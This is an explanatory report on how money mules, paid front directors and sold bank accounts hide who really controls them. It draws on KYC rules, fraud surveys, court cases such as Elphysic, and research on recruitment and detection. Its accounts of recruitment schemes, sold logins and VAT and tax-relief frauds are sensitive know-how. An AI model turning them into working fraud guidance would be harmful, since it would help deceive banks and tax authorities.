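# Money mules, straw owners and rented identities: how real people hide who is in control, and what detection rates suggest about AI

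## What identity checks establish and what they leave open

A front is a real person whose name is on an account, company or job while someone else, the controller, directs it and decides what happens to the money. A money mule receives money into a bank account and passes it on, or hands over the account itself. A straw director or straw owner lends a name to a company that somebody else runs. Other fronts rent out their identity, or an account that has already passed its checks, so that a stranger can work or trade under it. Some fronts know what they are part of, while others are unwitting.

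Banks and similar firms must by law establish who a customer is and, in part, what the account is for. These duties are commonly called know-your-customer (KYC) rules, and the statutory term for the checks is customer due diligence. Firms do much of this work at onboarding, when a customer applies, is checked and gets an account.

In an invented case, a student applies for a current account on her phone. She photographs her own passport, films her own face, gives her real address and selects "wages and household bills" as the purpose. Nothing she shows the bank is forged, and it accepts her. Two weeks later she sells the card and login to a man she met online, and from then on he decides what comes in and where it goes.

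People who work on bank fraud say this pattern is familiar. Biometric Update's *Mule fraud rises as banks struggle with post-onboarding identity checks* covers a 2026 survey in which Incognia, which sells fraud-detection software, questioned more than 500 specialists in fraud, risk and money laundering. More than eight in ten said that institutions detect mule activity after it happens rather than preventing it. Incognia's chief executive, André Ferraz, said that the accounts involved had often "passed every check at opening". Incognia has a commercial reason to stress this point because its product monitors accounts after they open, and a survey of opinion is weak evidence of how many accounts change hands. But what the checks test is enough to show that such accounts can pass them.

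### Three questions and five steps

An identity check can try to settle three separate things:

1. Does this person exist?
2. Is the applicant that person?
3. Is the applicant acting for themselves?

The UK tax authority HMRC, which supervises some businesses for money laundering, divides the legal duty slightly differently in *What due diligence measures are required*. It lists who the customer is, whether documents confirm it, and what the relationship is for. The purpose of the relationship is close to the question of whom the customer is acting for, but does not settle it. A mule can truthfully say an account is for receiving payments and still be receiving them for somebody else.

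Remote onboarding typically starts with an identity document, such as a passport. Software or a trained examiner checks its security features and printed codes and, if there is a chip, the issuing state's digital signature. A pass shows that a government has recorded a person with this name, date of birth and face. *The Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds Regulations* (2017), the UK's main rules in this field, require firms to verify identity from a reliable source independent of the customer. Under these rules, an official document counts as independent even when the customer supplies it.

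The applicant next takes a selfie or a short video, which software compares with the photograph in the document to tie the applicant to the passport. The software usually also checks that a live person is in front of the camera. The UK regulations also accept electronic identification if the process is secure and gives enough assurance that the person claiming an identity really has it. The student in the example fully meets that identity requirement.

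The firm then runs database checks, comparing the name, date of birth and address with outside records such as credit files, and searching sanctions lists. A long trail of consistent records makes it more likely that the person exists and lives where they say. The Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG), a body of financial trade associations, publishes the handbook that UK financial firms use to apply the regulations. This handbook, *Guidance Part I* (2020), treats an address as central to satisfying a firm that customers are who they say they are, especially customers with common names.

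The firm then asks what the account is for. Depending on the risk, JMLSG suggests asking about occupation, the expected source of funds, and the expected level and kind of activity. Customers mostly supply the answers themselves. The answers are mainly useful later, when the firm can compare them with the payments. For example, eleven transfers from strangers on the third day would not fit an account described as being for wages and bills.

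The last step is the beneficial-owner declaration. A beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company or asset. For a company, the applicant names the people behind it, and the firm may have a register to check. A private customer, if asked at all, may only have to tick a box stating that they act on their own behalf. This is the only one of the five steps that addresses the third question directly.

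### Fronts, stolen identities and invented people

Fraud statistics and news reports often group together several kinds of deception that fail at different points. A thief who applies with somebody else's details is impersonating a real person. A fraudster who uses a synthetic identity has invented a person, often by mixing real details with made-up ones. A front is a real person using their own passport.

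| Applicant | Does the person exist? | Is the applicant that person? | Acting for themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic identity | No | No such person | Does not arise |
| Stolen identity | Yes | No | Does not arise |
| Front from the start | Yes | Yes | No |
| Customer who sells the account later | Yes | Yes | Yes at onboarding, no afterwards |

Spending on better forgery detection and better tests for a live face helps against synthetic and stolen identities. It does nothing against a willing front, because the documents are genuine and the live face belongs to the person they name. Even a near-perfect document-based check would not change the outcome of the student's application.

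Cifas, a British fraud-prevention service through which nearly 800 member organisations share records, makes a similar distinction in its figures. *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reports over 242,000 cases of "identity fraud" in 2025 and, separately, over 106,000 cases of "misuse of facility", in which the genuine holder abuses their own account or product. The misuse category includes mules, but also people who cheat a lender entirely for their own benefit, so its total doesn't show how many cases involved fronts. Cifas has since introduced a filing category specifically for money mules.

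Cifas also records "facility takeover", in which a criminal seizes an existing account. The account holder is a victim who agreed to nothing, unlike the student, who was a seller. The two cases can look much alike to the bank, at least at first, because in both a new person is logging in to an account under a verified name. They differ in whether the holder consented, which neither the passport nor the login data can show. A victim will usually complain, but a mule who has taken the money has good reason to keep quiet.

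### For whom does the customer act?

No official document shows that a person is acting for themselves. Passports record names, dates and faces, and credit files record addresses and debts, but an arrangement between a student and a man she met online does not appear in any register that a bank could consult at onboarding. Only the front and the controller know about it. If the bank asks, a paid front has a reason to lie, and an unwitting one may give a false answer in good faith. The bank therefore has to rely on the customer's answer and any circumstances that cast doubt on it.

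The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets international standards on money laundering, addresses this problem in Recommendation 10, which says firms must identify the beneficial owner and take reasonable measures to verify that person's identity. FATF's definition of a beneficial owner covers not only the people behind companies but also any human being on whose behalf someone else carries out a transaction. Under that definition, the man who bought the student's login is a beneficial owner, and her bank should know who he is.

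EU law follows the same pattern. *Directive (EU) 2015/849 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) requires firms to identify the customer from independent sources, identify the beneficial owner and take reasonable measures to verify that person's identity, understand the purpose of the relationship, and monitor it afterwards. Member states apply these duties through their own laws, and the directive stays in force until 9 July 2027, according to EU Monitor's *Directive (EU) 2015/849 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015).

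The directive and the UK regulations also require a firm to check the identity and authority of anyone who "purports to act on behalf of the customer". This duty covers people who act openly for someone else, such as a daughter who manages her father's savings or a bookkeeper who runs a company's payments. It does not cover a front, who presents as the principal while the real principal stays out of sight. Nor does it cover a controller who has the login, because he purports to *be* the customer. JMLSG's guidance on verifying the authority of people who act for others was among the passages up for amendment in 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *UK JMLSG consults on amendments to Part 1 of AML/CFT guidance* (2026), but a check on declared authority cannot detect a controller who declares none.

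In the July 2020 text of its UK guidance, JMLSG tells firms to treat a private customer as their own beneficial owner unless something about the transaction or the surrounding circumstances indicates otherwise. It says explicitly that firms therefore have no duty to search proactively for anyone else. If the customer appears not to be acting on their own behalf, the firm should make "appropriate enquiries". If the customer turns out to be "fronting for another individual", the firm should collect the same information about that individual as it would about a customer.

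Checks on the person behind the customer are also looser. The firm must take reasonable measures until it is satisfied that it knows who the beneficial owner is. JMLSG lets the firm decide, based on the risk, whether to search public records, demand independent evidence or ask the customer. In low-risk cases it may be reasonable to rely on what the customer supplies, including a spoken confirmation, as long as the firm writes it down.

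There is a decent case for this presumption, because nearly all private customers do act for themselves, and a bank would spend a great deal investigating every one of them for a hidden principal. If firms had to ask customers whom they were acting for, honest customers and paid fronts alike would mostly answer "myself", though the question might deter a few people or make a later prosecution easier. The weakness is that a firm's duty to enquire depends on it *appearing* that someone else is behind the customer, and when the front is competent, nothing in the document, the face match or the database results will suggest this.

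The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, states the duty more explicitly than the directive and will apply to banks from 10 July 2027. Article 20 lists, as a separate item, identifying and verifying any human being on whose behalf, or for whose benefit, the customer carries out a transaction or activity. Article 22 lists the details a firm must normally collect about that person, including full name, date and place of birth, nationality and residence. In practice, the duty still takes effect only once the firm knows or suspects that such a person exists, and one permitted way to verify the person's identity is to take reasonable measures to obtain the information from the customer.

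Another clause in the same regulation, in Article 19, may matter more for sold accounts. It requires firms to carry out due diligence when they doubt whether the person they are dealing with is the customer or someone authorised to act for the customer. The existing rules focus mainly on the quality of the original evidence. JMLSG, for instance, says that a firm which has satisfactorily verified a customer has no obligation to verify again unless doubts arise about the truth or adequacy of what it collected. Such doubts need never arise in the student's case, because her passport is still genuine after she sells the account. The new trigger concerns who is using the account now, but a firm will still need some reason to doubt, and that has to come from how the account is used. Firms must already check that payments are consistent with what they know of the customer. For a front who gave good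 documents and a plausible purpose, this monitoring is the first check with much chance of working.

### Four ways to measure detection

Any method for finding fronts after onboarding will miss some and flag some innocent customers. Four easily confused numbers measure how well it works. In an example with invented figures, a bank has 10,000 accounts, mules hold 100 of them, and the bank's detection program flags 258 accounts as suspicious.

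| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mule accounts | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Innocent accounts | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 258 | 9,742 | 10,000 |

- **Base rate** is the share of all accounts that are mules: 100 out of 10,000, or 1%.
- **Recall** is the share of all true mules that the method finds: 60 out of 100, or 60%.
- **False-alarm rate** is the share of innocent accounts that the method wrongly flags: 198 out of 9,900, or 2%.
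- **Precision** is the share of flagged accounts that really are mules: 60 out of 258, or about 23%.

A false-alarm rate of 2% sounds low, yet more than three-quarters of the flagged customers have done nothing wrong. The reason is that innocent accounts outnumber mule accounts by 99 to 1, so a small slice of the innocent is larger than most of the guilty. Precision follows from the other three numbers:

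precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

If mules hold only 10 of the 10,000 accounts, the same program finds 6 of them and wrongly flags about 200 of the other 9,990. Recall is still 60% and the false-alarm rate is still 2%, but precision drops to about 3%, or one real mule for every 34 accounts staff must investigate. Precision at one bank is therefore a poor guide to precision at another with a different share of mules, even if both run the same software.

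Recall is usually the number a reader most wants, and it is the hardest to get. A bank can estimate precision by investigating the accounts it has flagged. To calculate recall, it would also need to know about the 40 mules in the unflagged column, but its own records list them as ordinary customers.

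## How bank account holders are recruited as mules

The student in the example knew that she was selling her login, even if she never asked what the buyer wanted it for. Other mules believe they have found a job or are helping a partner, and some act under threat. These differences affect how much a bank or the police can learn by questioning a mule.

### What mules know and why they take part

British officials use the FBI's categories to sort mules by how much they know. Complicit mules know that they are moving criminal money, witting mules suspect it or ignore obvious signs, and unwitting mules have no idea. *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Home office, the UK's interior ministry, uses these categories. The researchers surveyed 99 people who said they had acted as mules, and interviewed nine former mules and eleven professionals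 from banks, police forces and support organisations. The survey included only people who said they would consider a mule-like offer, and all nine former mules interviewed were unwitting, so the results don't describe mules in general.

Mules differ in motive and in how much they know. Some do it for money and know they are laundering funds, while others do it for money and avoid asking questions. A third group has been deceived by a fake job or romance, and a fourth is coerced.

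A paid mule who knows what is going on has reason to lie. Bank staff told Jeffreson and colleagues that people they took to be willing participants often ignored their messages, kept changing their story or had no evidence to show. A bank that asks may learn only that the customer can't explain the money. That may justify a closer look at the account, but it is weak evidence of guilt, since honest customers also ignore messages that look like scams. The police may learn more, because a willing mule has dealt with a recruiter and may know the recruiter's phone number or username, or a meeting place.

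An incurious mule often knows more than she realises. One interviewee, a mother with several part-time jobs, accepted a friend's offer of quick payment for little effort. A man she did not know then phoned and stayed on the line while she forwarded the money. She made two or three transfers of about £15,000, keeping £2,000 from each, and never asked who the man was or where the money was going. She could not have told her bank what the payments were for, but she could have given it the friend's name and the caller's number. The study classes her as unwitting, though £2,000 for a few minutes' work might have made other people suspicious.

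Deceived mules are the most helpful to banks. Bank staff said they tend to answer questions and send screenshots of their conversations with recruiters. Another interviewee thought she was a freelance translator on £10 an hour. She had a phone interview, a contract and real articles to translate, and her "manager" told her to pass on client payments after deducting a 3% commission. She could have shown her bank all of this, and a fraud investigator would probably have recognised the scheme at once. But she knew only the cover story about her employer, so her honest answers would have led investigators only to a recruiter's messages and a fake firm.

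A coerced mule may know who the controller is but be unable to say so. In one case, an abusive partner paid money into a woman's account and set up repeat payments out of it. She later looked at his laptop and found that the money was going to a gang, which few mules could discover. Professionals told the researchers that victims of domestic abuse could stop acting as mules only after leaving the relationship or reporting the abuse. If a bank phones such a customer at home, the controller may dictate her answer. Some survey respondents suggested that banks offer a warning password that customers could use to ask for help discreetly.

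People also move between these groups. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, in *Former Department of Defense Employee Pleads Guilty to Laundering Millions of Dollars*, describes a man who fell for a romance fraud in late 2022 and went on to launder millions of dollars for scammers based in Nigeria. A British support organisation told Jeffreson and colleagues about a lonely client who kept moving money for a supposed partner after the bank had explained what was happening. Someone who answers honestly at a first interview may therefore be knowingly involved a month later.

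### Where recruiters find them

The 99 British mules described 251 episodes. In 80% of them, the request came from a friend, relative or romantic partner, and in 10% from a stranger or someone a mutual contact had just introduced. However, "friend" and "partner" included people the mule had met only online, so some of them may have been scammers. First contact came most often by email (29%) or text and messaging apps (24%), followed by word of mouth (18%).

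In about three-quarters of the episodes, the mule used an existing personal bank account, so the bank had already onboarded the customer before anyone made the offer.

Dutch researchers have found a similar mix of online and personal contact. *Recruiting co-offenders for financial cybercrime* (Bekkers, Leukfeldt and Kleemans, 2024) analysed 15 closed police investigations into criminal networks. The core members found mules and other helpers on Telegram and Snapchat as well as in person. Some helpers received the money they were promised, while others were manipulated and possibly threatened with violence. Some approached the network themselves. Other research by Bekkers, described by the university VU Amsterdam, found that recruiters also approach young people in schoolyards and metro stations and through vague acquaintances from the neighbourhood.

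Financial trouble is common among people who agree to act as mules. In the British survey, 51% of mules reported severe financial stress in the past five years, compared with 34% of people who were willing to act as mules but had never done so. Sixty per cent of the mules had been victims of fraud, compared with 38% of the willing group, though some mules may have been counting the mule episode as fraud.

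Many people also don't know that the arrangement is illegal. In a separate poll of 2,233 UK adults for the Home Office, respondents read about a woman who gives an organisation access to her bank account for £5,000 plus commission. Only 37% said this was illegal, and 36% thought it was legal.

### Your Mule Cashout

Years before the translator was recruited, an organisation called Your Mule Cashout (YMCO) used the same kind of fake job on a far larger scale. It ran from 2007 to 2014 and recruited more than 15,000 unwitting mules in the United States, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and Australia (Reddick, 2026, *Leader of vast money mule operation that laundered cybercriminal proceeds pleads guilty*).

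YMCO built websites for fake companies and advertised jobs on them. Applicants took an employment test, received a contract and reviewed company policy. They then entered their bank details on the fake company's website. YMCO told them their job was to receive money into their own accounts and send it on to legitimate company accounts overseas.

The money came from hackers who had used malware to break into 750 US bank accounts. Mules mostly used Western Union or MoneyGram to wire it to Eastern Europe, where "cash-out contractors" collected it, took a cut and delivered the rest to YMCO. The organisation laundered at least $10 million this way.

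One of these mules could have given investigators the name of a fake employer, its website address and the names of the people who collected the wires, but none of this leads directly to the people in charge. Oleg Korniev, one of YMCO's principals, pleaded guilty in a US federal court on 8 October 2026, nearly ten years after his indictment and twelve years after the operation ended. He faces between two and fifty years in prison. Four Ukrainians connected to YMCO received sentences of 37 to 63 months in 2018.

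Some of the 15,000 people labeled "unwitting" probably had doubts about an employer that needed their personal accounts, which would make them "witting" in the FBI's terms.

### The Bronx bank branches

A New York gang case involved much less paperwork. According to the Bronx District Attorney's *8 Reputed "Shiesty 66" Gangmembers/Associates Sentenced in Massive Fraud* (2026), the defendants stole more than $10 million between April 2022 and September 2023. All eight pleaded guilty, three to enterprise corruption and one only to a weapons charge. The case is therefore more than an accusation, but the details about recruits come from the prosecutors.

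The group advertised on social media for people who would hand over their debit cards. It paid a bad cheque into the cardholder's account and withdrew cash against it at a cash machine. It gave the cardholder a share and told them to report the card stolen. If the bank had questioned the cardholder, it would have heard a rehearsed story of theft, and the records might well have matched the story, since someone else had used the card.

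The defendants also recruited homeless people and people with drug or alcohol problems, and went with them into bank branches to open accounts. One defendant, Moussa Cisse, coerced a woman into trying to open an account with a fraudulent cheque. She was caught, and he drove off with her children in the back seat.

The same group also tried impersonation, but a teller became suspicious and raised the alarm when one defendant went into a bank with a forged passport in a dead person's name. Both failures involved a forgery, a cheque in one case and a passport in the other. A homeless person opening an account with genuine papers gives the teller no such clue, although a companion who does the talking might. Pape (2026) notes in *How a $10M check-fraud ring in Bronx exploited the homeless* that the controls the group beat were mostly checks by staff at a branch counter. Requiring customers to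 appear in person would not by itself have kept these recruits out.

### Are mules the scarce input in online theft?

If recruiting mules is hard, then anything that makes it harder should reduce theft. Florêncio and Herley, two Microsoft researchers, made this case in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) and developed it in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011). Their argument concerns US consumer accounts and starts from the rules on refunds.

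A US rule called Regulation E limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the customer reports it promptly. The bank has to refund the rest. If anyone with a password could make an untraceable, irreversible transfer, dishonest customers could send their own money to a secret account, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks could not survive this for long, so they must be able to reverse transfers that need only a password. For payments they can't reverse, such as a Western Union transfer, they want identification and a signature.

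A thief with a stolen password can therefore move money but can't easily keep it. He needs somebody who will accept a reversible payment and make an irreversible one. Florêncio and Herley illustrate this with a $9,000 theft in which the mule keeps 10%:

| | Before anyone notices | After the bank reverses the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

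Florêncio and Herley conclude that the thief is really robbing the mule. This is true in principle, but many mules don't have $8,100 to lose, so the bank is left with a bad debt. Florêncio and Herley suggest that banks recover perhaps 30% from mules.

The price and number of stolen bank logins suggest that mules are scarce. Criminals advertised logins for at most 5% of the account balance, and often for far less. They would charge more if emptying the account were easy, so most of the value must lie in getting the money out. Passwords were also plentiful. Researchers who observed one network of infected computers for ten days found 8,310 banking passwords, or about 300,000 a year at that rate. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled a single transfer, so using all those passwords would have taken about 300,000 mules a year. The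 technology company Cisco estimated that stolen logins might outnumber the available mule capacity by as much as 10,000 to one.

Florêncio and Herley point out that these were only asking prices, and nobody had observed a sale. Passwords would also be cheap if banks' fraud detection were the main obstacle, which the two researchers name as another possible explanation. The two explanations are hard to separate, because if a bank freezes a mule account after one transfer instead of five, thieves need five times as many mules.

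More recent evidence suggests that recruiters easily reach people. *More than €7m laundered through money mule accounts in 12 months* (Irish Times, 2026) reports October 2026 figures from FraudSMART, the Irish banks' fraud-awareness campaign. Almost half of young adults had been approached by people looking to use accounts to transfer money, and a "significant percentage" of those aged 18 to 34 would consider letting others use theirs. "Approached" can cover anything from a mass message to a personal request, and saying in a survey that you would consider an offer is very different from accepting one.

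A UK poll of 2,114 people aged 16 to 75, conducted for the Home Office, produced much lower figures. In it, 10% of recent victims of fraud or cybercrime and 4% of everyone else said someone had directly asked them to receive money into a personal account. Age and wording could account for much of the difference. AMLTRIX, a compliance firm, reviewed more than 2,300 Instagram posts under "quick-money" hashtags and judged about 24% to be likely mule recruitment, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Instagram posts fuel surge in money mule recruitment schemes* (2025). The firm had picked high-risk hashtags, so the result shows that such posts are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how many people respond.

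In a Dutch survey of young people, reported by Bekkers, Van Houten and colleagues in *Money Mules and Cybercrime Involvement Mechanisms*, less than 1% said they had been a mule. Respondents may well have hidden it or failed to recognise it, but even if the true share were several times higher, it would be much smaller than the share recruiters approach.

Evidence on pay is thin. These are the terms that five of the British interviewees described:

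| Who asked | What the mule did | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| A friend | One transfer of £2,000 | Kept £500 |
| A friend's contact, by phone | Two or three transfers of about £15,000 | Kept £2,000 from each |
| A former colleague | Three transfers | Promised £200, received part of it |
| A rapper's supposed friend, on Snapchat | Opened an account and handed over access | Promised £1,000 to £2,000, received nothing |
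| A fake translation employer | Collected payments of £50 to £60 and passed them on | Offered £10 an hour plus 3% |

The first two mules kept 25% and about 13% of the money, well above the 5% ceiling for a stolen login in the older data. This fits the idea that a cooperative mule is worth more than a password. But recruiters can pay deceived mules almost no commission, and a few interviews can't establish a market price. None of these sums looks generous compared with the risk of losing a bank account or being prosecuted.

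YMCO's numbers fit less well with a shortage of recruits. It had 15,000 mules and 750 hacked accounts, or twenty mules per hacked account. Krebs put the value of a mule at slightly less than $10,000, so a little over 1,000 mules could have moved the whole $10 million in the case. Perhaps most recruits never received a transfer or failed to complete one, or perhaps the true total was much higher. If most of them moved nothing, then people were easy to recruit, but accounts that stayed open and whose holders followed instructions were scarce.

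Florêncio and Herley's explanation of why thieves need mules still seems right for the kind of theft they describe. Their claim that mules are scarce holds up better for mules who carry out the transfer than for people willing to listen to an offer.

### How a front can let the controller down

Once stolen money reaches a mule's account, the bank takes instructions from the mule. If the mule keeps the money, the controller can't realistically sue. Florêncio and Herley describe the resulting dilemma. Banks will eventually spot the account, so the controller wants to move as much money as possible through it before then. But a large sum may tempt the mule to keep it and give up future commissions, and a rapid series of payments makes the account's purpose obvious to the bank. A mule who keeps the money will probably lose it when the bank reverses the payment, but the controller still doesn't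 get it.

Several arrangements in the British interviews limited this risk, whether or not the recruiters intended them to. The man on the phone stayed on the line with the mother until she had sent the money. The translator had to forward payments whenever they added up to £160 or £170, so she never held much. The young man who answered the rapper's post gave the recruiter direct access to his account and watched money come and go without getting any of it. He was still the account holder, though, and could have called the bank.

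Mules can also become suspicious and stop. One interviewee, hired as a "product distributor", grew suspicious when money arrived but no products did. He was filling in a Western Union form at a post office when he asked his parents for advice. They told him to stop, and he left without sending anything. The recruiters reminded him that they knew where he lived, and he called the police. The translator stopped after six days because she happened to fill in the researchers' survey and recognised her job in the questions. She contacted her bank and the police while the recruiters were still demanding the remaining money.

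Threats may keep a mule compliant, but they can also drive one to go to the police, as they did here. Violence sometimes keeps a mule under control, at least for a while. When the woman with the abusive partner cancelled his first repeat payment, he raped her and then went on using her account without her knowledge. She escaped one day when he left the door unlocked.

Mules who are caught often talk. *Cybercrime, money mules and situational crime prevention* (Leukfeldt and Kleemans, 2019) studied mules' motives and excuses using 112 statements from 14 Dutch criminal investigations. The controller's best protection is often that the mule knows little. A false employer provides this protection as well as helping with recruitment, because the mule can cooperate fully without identifying anyone. A partner who coerces someone into acting as a mule lacks this protection, because the victim can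 name them as soon as it is safe to speak.

Nobody seems to have measured how often fronts defect. At least three of the nine British interviewees broke off, or tried to, while the controller still wanted more from them, and none described keeping more of the stolen money than their agreed pay. We can't calculate a rate from these interviews, because the researchers excluded anyone facing prosecution and found no willing mules to interview. Many arrangements also end before the front's loyalty is tested much. About 36% of the episodes in the survey were one-offs, and some recruiters stopped calling after one or two transfers, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

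The controllers' own records would be the best source for a real figure on how many mules fail to forward a payment. An organisation like YMCO, which had its recruits enter their bank details on a website, could have recorded who received money and who sent it on. Investigators who seized such records could count the mules who didn't send it on, but they would still have to separate those who backed out from those whose bank stopped them first.

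## People paid to be named as company directors or owners

A mule can usually offer a controller one or two bank accounts. A straw director provides a company, which can own property, sign contracts, employ people, borrow money and open more bank accounts. The straw director signs the documents, but the controller makes the decisions. A straw owner holds the company's shares under the same arrangement, and one person is often both director and owner.

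Swedes call someone paid to be named as a company's director or owner a *målvakt* (goalkeeper), and Czechs use the term "white horse". A målvakt usually knows little about the company but will take the legal blame for it in return for pay, according to *Fördjupad studie av effekter på den ekonomiska brottsligheten efter avskaffande av revisionsplikten* (2020), a study by Sweden's Economic Crime Authority (Ekobrottsmyndigheten).

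Some crimes, including VAT fraud, need a company, according to Polisen, the Swedish police. A company can also issue fake invoices, claim employment subsidies and report false wages. The false wages give people an income record they can use to get sick pay or credit. An existing company may have a trading history that suppliers trust. One company in the Swedish study changed hands in mid-2016 and got new directors who knew nothing about its business. Over the next six months, someone used its name to obtain goods worth at least 4 million kronor and never paid for them.

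### The mini umbrella companies

The First-tier Tribunal's *Elphysic Limited & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), a British tax decision, describes in detail how organisers hired directors. Four companies, Elphysic, Phyarreidon, Rosscana and Zraytumbiax, appealed against HMRC as test cases for thousands of others. Each had employed between nine and 56 temporary workers and supplied them to recruitment agencies through a middleman.

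Splitting a workforce among many small companies multiplies tax reliefs, according to HMRC's *Mini umbrella company fraud*. At the time, the Employment Allowance took up to £4,000 a year off a small employer's national insurance bill. The VAT Flat Rate Scheme let a small firm charge customers the full rate of VAT but pay HMRC a lower, fixed percentage of its turnover. One large employer could have claimed the allowance only once, if at all, and would have been too big for the VAT scheme. To claim separately, the small companies had to look independent, so each needed its own director and owner.

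The organisers first recruited British people on Facebook. Elphysic's first director was paid £80 per company to sign four letters, which would come to £1,920 for the 24 companies she briefly headed. She resigned from Elphysic after less than three weeks. Two weeks later, somebody applied for VAT registration in her name, giving her correct address and a phone number she did not recognise. When an HMRC officer asked whether she had registered any of the companies for PAYE, the system for taxing wages, she asked what PAYE was. Another woman became a director of about 58 companies after filling in what she thought was a survey that paid £75. A third woman signed up her husband without telling him.

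People in the Philippines then took over as directors and shareholders. The recruiter, Compass Star, asked for identity documents, interviewed applicants by phone and paid them 10,000 pesos a year, or about £150. Successful applicants chose a company in an app. Rosscana's director chose that company because its name was easy to pronounce, while Zraytumbiax's director found every other option greyed out. The new directors then bought a recommended package that included a bank account and a back-office firm, which ran the payroll and prepared tax returns for them to approve. They could refuse to approve a document but never did.

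None of the four women received a salary or dividend from her company. Compass Star paid them the same amount however the company performed, and the bank records show how little was left in the accounts:

| Company | Received from customers | Spent on workers | Final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elphysic | £41,995 | £36,451 | £1 |
| Rosscana | £96,445 | £84,286 | £2 |
| Zraytumbiax | £93,351 | £78,870 | £0 |

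Much of the rest went on back-office fees, bank charges and training discs. Elphysic spent £1,600 on the discs, though its director agreed she could have researched the same material for little or nothing.

Like bank mules, the front directors passed the checks with genuine documents. The VAT applications gave the British recruits' real names and dates of birth. HMRC's telephone helpline registered the companies for PAYE without asking for documents. The middlemen's supplier questionnaire asked for directors' identity documents, but the tribunal saw no sign that the directors had filled it in themselves.

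HMRC noticed the pattern when it compared companies. Elphysic's file on its own would have shown a small firm with a foreign director, which is not very suspicious. In 2019 an HMRC data analyst studying non-resident directors found large numbers of Filipinos whose companies shared the same UK addresses. He began producing monthly lists of suspect companies and the links between them, using data that anyone can download from Companies House, the UK's company registry. Elphysic shared its address with 214 mini umbrella companies, and Phyarreidon's last address had been used by 585. The organisers had bought phone numbers in consecutive blocks and given each new company the next one. Helpline staff recognised the same voices registering several companies per call, with the same dogs and what sounded like chickens in the background.

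Jon Funtanilla, who set up the Compass Star system, told the tribunal he wanted everything to be lawful and had relied on a tax barrister's opinion. HMRC's main decision-maker said the model was fraudulent but did not accuse any individual of dishonesty. According to the accountancy firm RSM UK, the tribunal agreed that the scheme as a whole was fraudulent. Tax Policy Associates' *The outrageous £50m tax scheme that was KC-approved* (2023) describes a scheme of the same design with 10,000 companies and 10,000 Filipino recruits.

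### Missing traders and absent directors

Straw directors can also help to steal VAT. In one Swedish case, a company bought precious metals abroad, so it had paid no Swedish VAT to its suppliers. A second company, with a straw director, gave it false invoices that made the metal look like a domestic purchase with VAT included. At the Swedish rate of 25%, an invoice for metal worth 1 million kronor would show another 250,000 in VAT, which the buyer could deduct from its own VAT bill. The second company declared nothing. Investigators call a company in this role a missing trader. The case involved more than 25 million kronor in tax. The organisers received long prison sentences, but prosecutors did not charge the straw director.

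The Swedish authority examined 47 companies with 17 straw directors between them. All 47 had gone bankrupt, with a combined shortfall of about 68 million kronor. Prosecutors charged only two of the 17. Both said they had not known they were on a board, and the courts acquitted them. Others had left the country or were already facing more serious charges. One man told investigators that he had lent his name because he owed money to someone he did not dare to name. The authority had chosen people who appeared on many boards, so these numbers don't give a conviction rate for straw directors in general.

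In Sweden, it is an offence to join a board without intending to take part in the business, or to help appoint such a person, if this tends to hide who really runs the company. It is difficult to prove what a passive front knew, so it may be easier to convict one who plays an active part. HMRC reported that a court sentenced one such front, a man who had posed as a scrap metal dealer in a £17 million missing-trader fraud in England, along with the ringleader and his bookkeeper.

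A Swedish laundering case also shows that asking for an explanation gives a bank little protection. Companies in the scheme, one of which had a straw director at the time, made 94 cash withdrawals totalling 19.57 million kronor. Whoever collected the cash showed online advertisements for construction machinery. The money was supposedly for 101 machines, but nobody bought any.

### De facto and shadow directors

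British courts can treat someone as a director even if the register names somebody else. The Companies Act 2006 defines a director as anyone "occupying the position of director, by whatever name called". A de facto director is a person who does a director's job without a valid appointment, for example by negotiating contracts and deciding which bills to pay. A shadow director is a person whose instructions the company's directors usually follow. Both can be disqualified from running companies. They can also be ordered to contribute to a failed company's debts if they let it keep trading when they should have known it would fail.

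A controller who sends instructions to an obedient straw director fits the definition of a shadow director well. But the law exempts professional advice, so an organiser can claim to have been only an adviser. Compass Star told recruits in writing that they could accept advice but had to make the final decisions themselves. A court would have to compare that wording with what happened in practice, including that the directors approved everything.

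Extra layers of companies can make it harder to show that the person in control is legally a director. In *HMRC v Holland* (2010), the UK Supreme Court considered a man who ran 42 small companies through another company that was their sole registered director. By three votes to two, it held that he was not a de facto director of the 42, because he had acted only as a director of that other company.

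In the Elphysic case, the First-tier Tribunal refused the companies their reliefs but ruled that HMRC could not cancel their VAT registrations, because the directors did not know they were taking part in a fraud. The Upper Tribunal reversed the ruling on registrations in *Elphysic Limited & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), holding that HMRC did not have to show that the directors knew, or should have known, about the fraud. A straw director's ignorance no longer protects the company's VAT registration, though it may still be a defence to a criminal charge.

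According to *The High Court ruled*, an article by the law firm Dostupný advokát, Czech law also looks at what people actually do, so a managing director who hands an indebted company to a white horse does not escape responsibility for it.

### What Companies House now checks

Companies House has required directors and "people with significant control", its term for beneficial owners, to verify their identities since 18 November 2025. A new company can't be formed until its directors have done so. People can verify with the government's One Login app, by answering security questions online or at a Post Office (Companies House, 2025). They can also use an authorised agent. Each person then receives a code to link to their roles.

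Take-up of identity verification was slow at first. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) quotes official figures showing that 55% of directorships and 42% of entries for people with significant control met the requirements by the end of June 2026. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reports that by 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their annual confirmation statement, and another 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement. The June figures count appointments and the November figures count companies, so they can't be compared directly.

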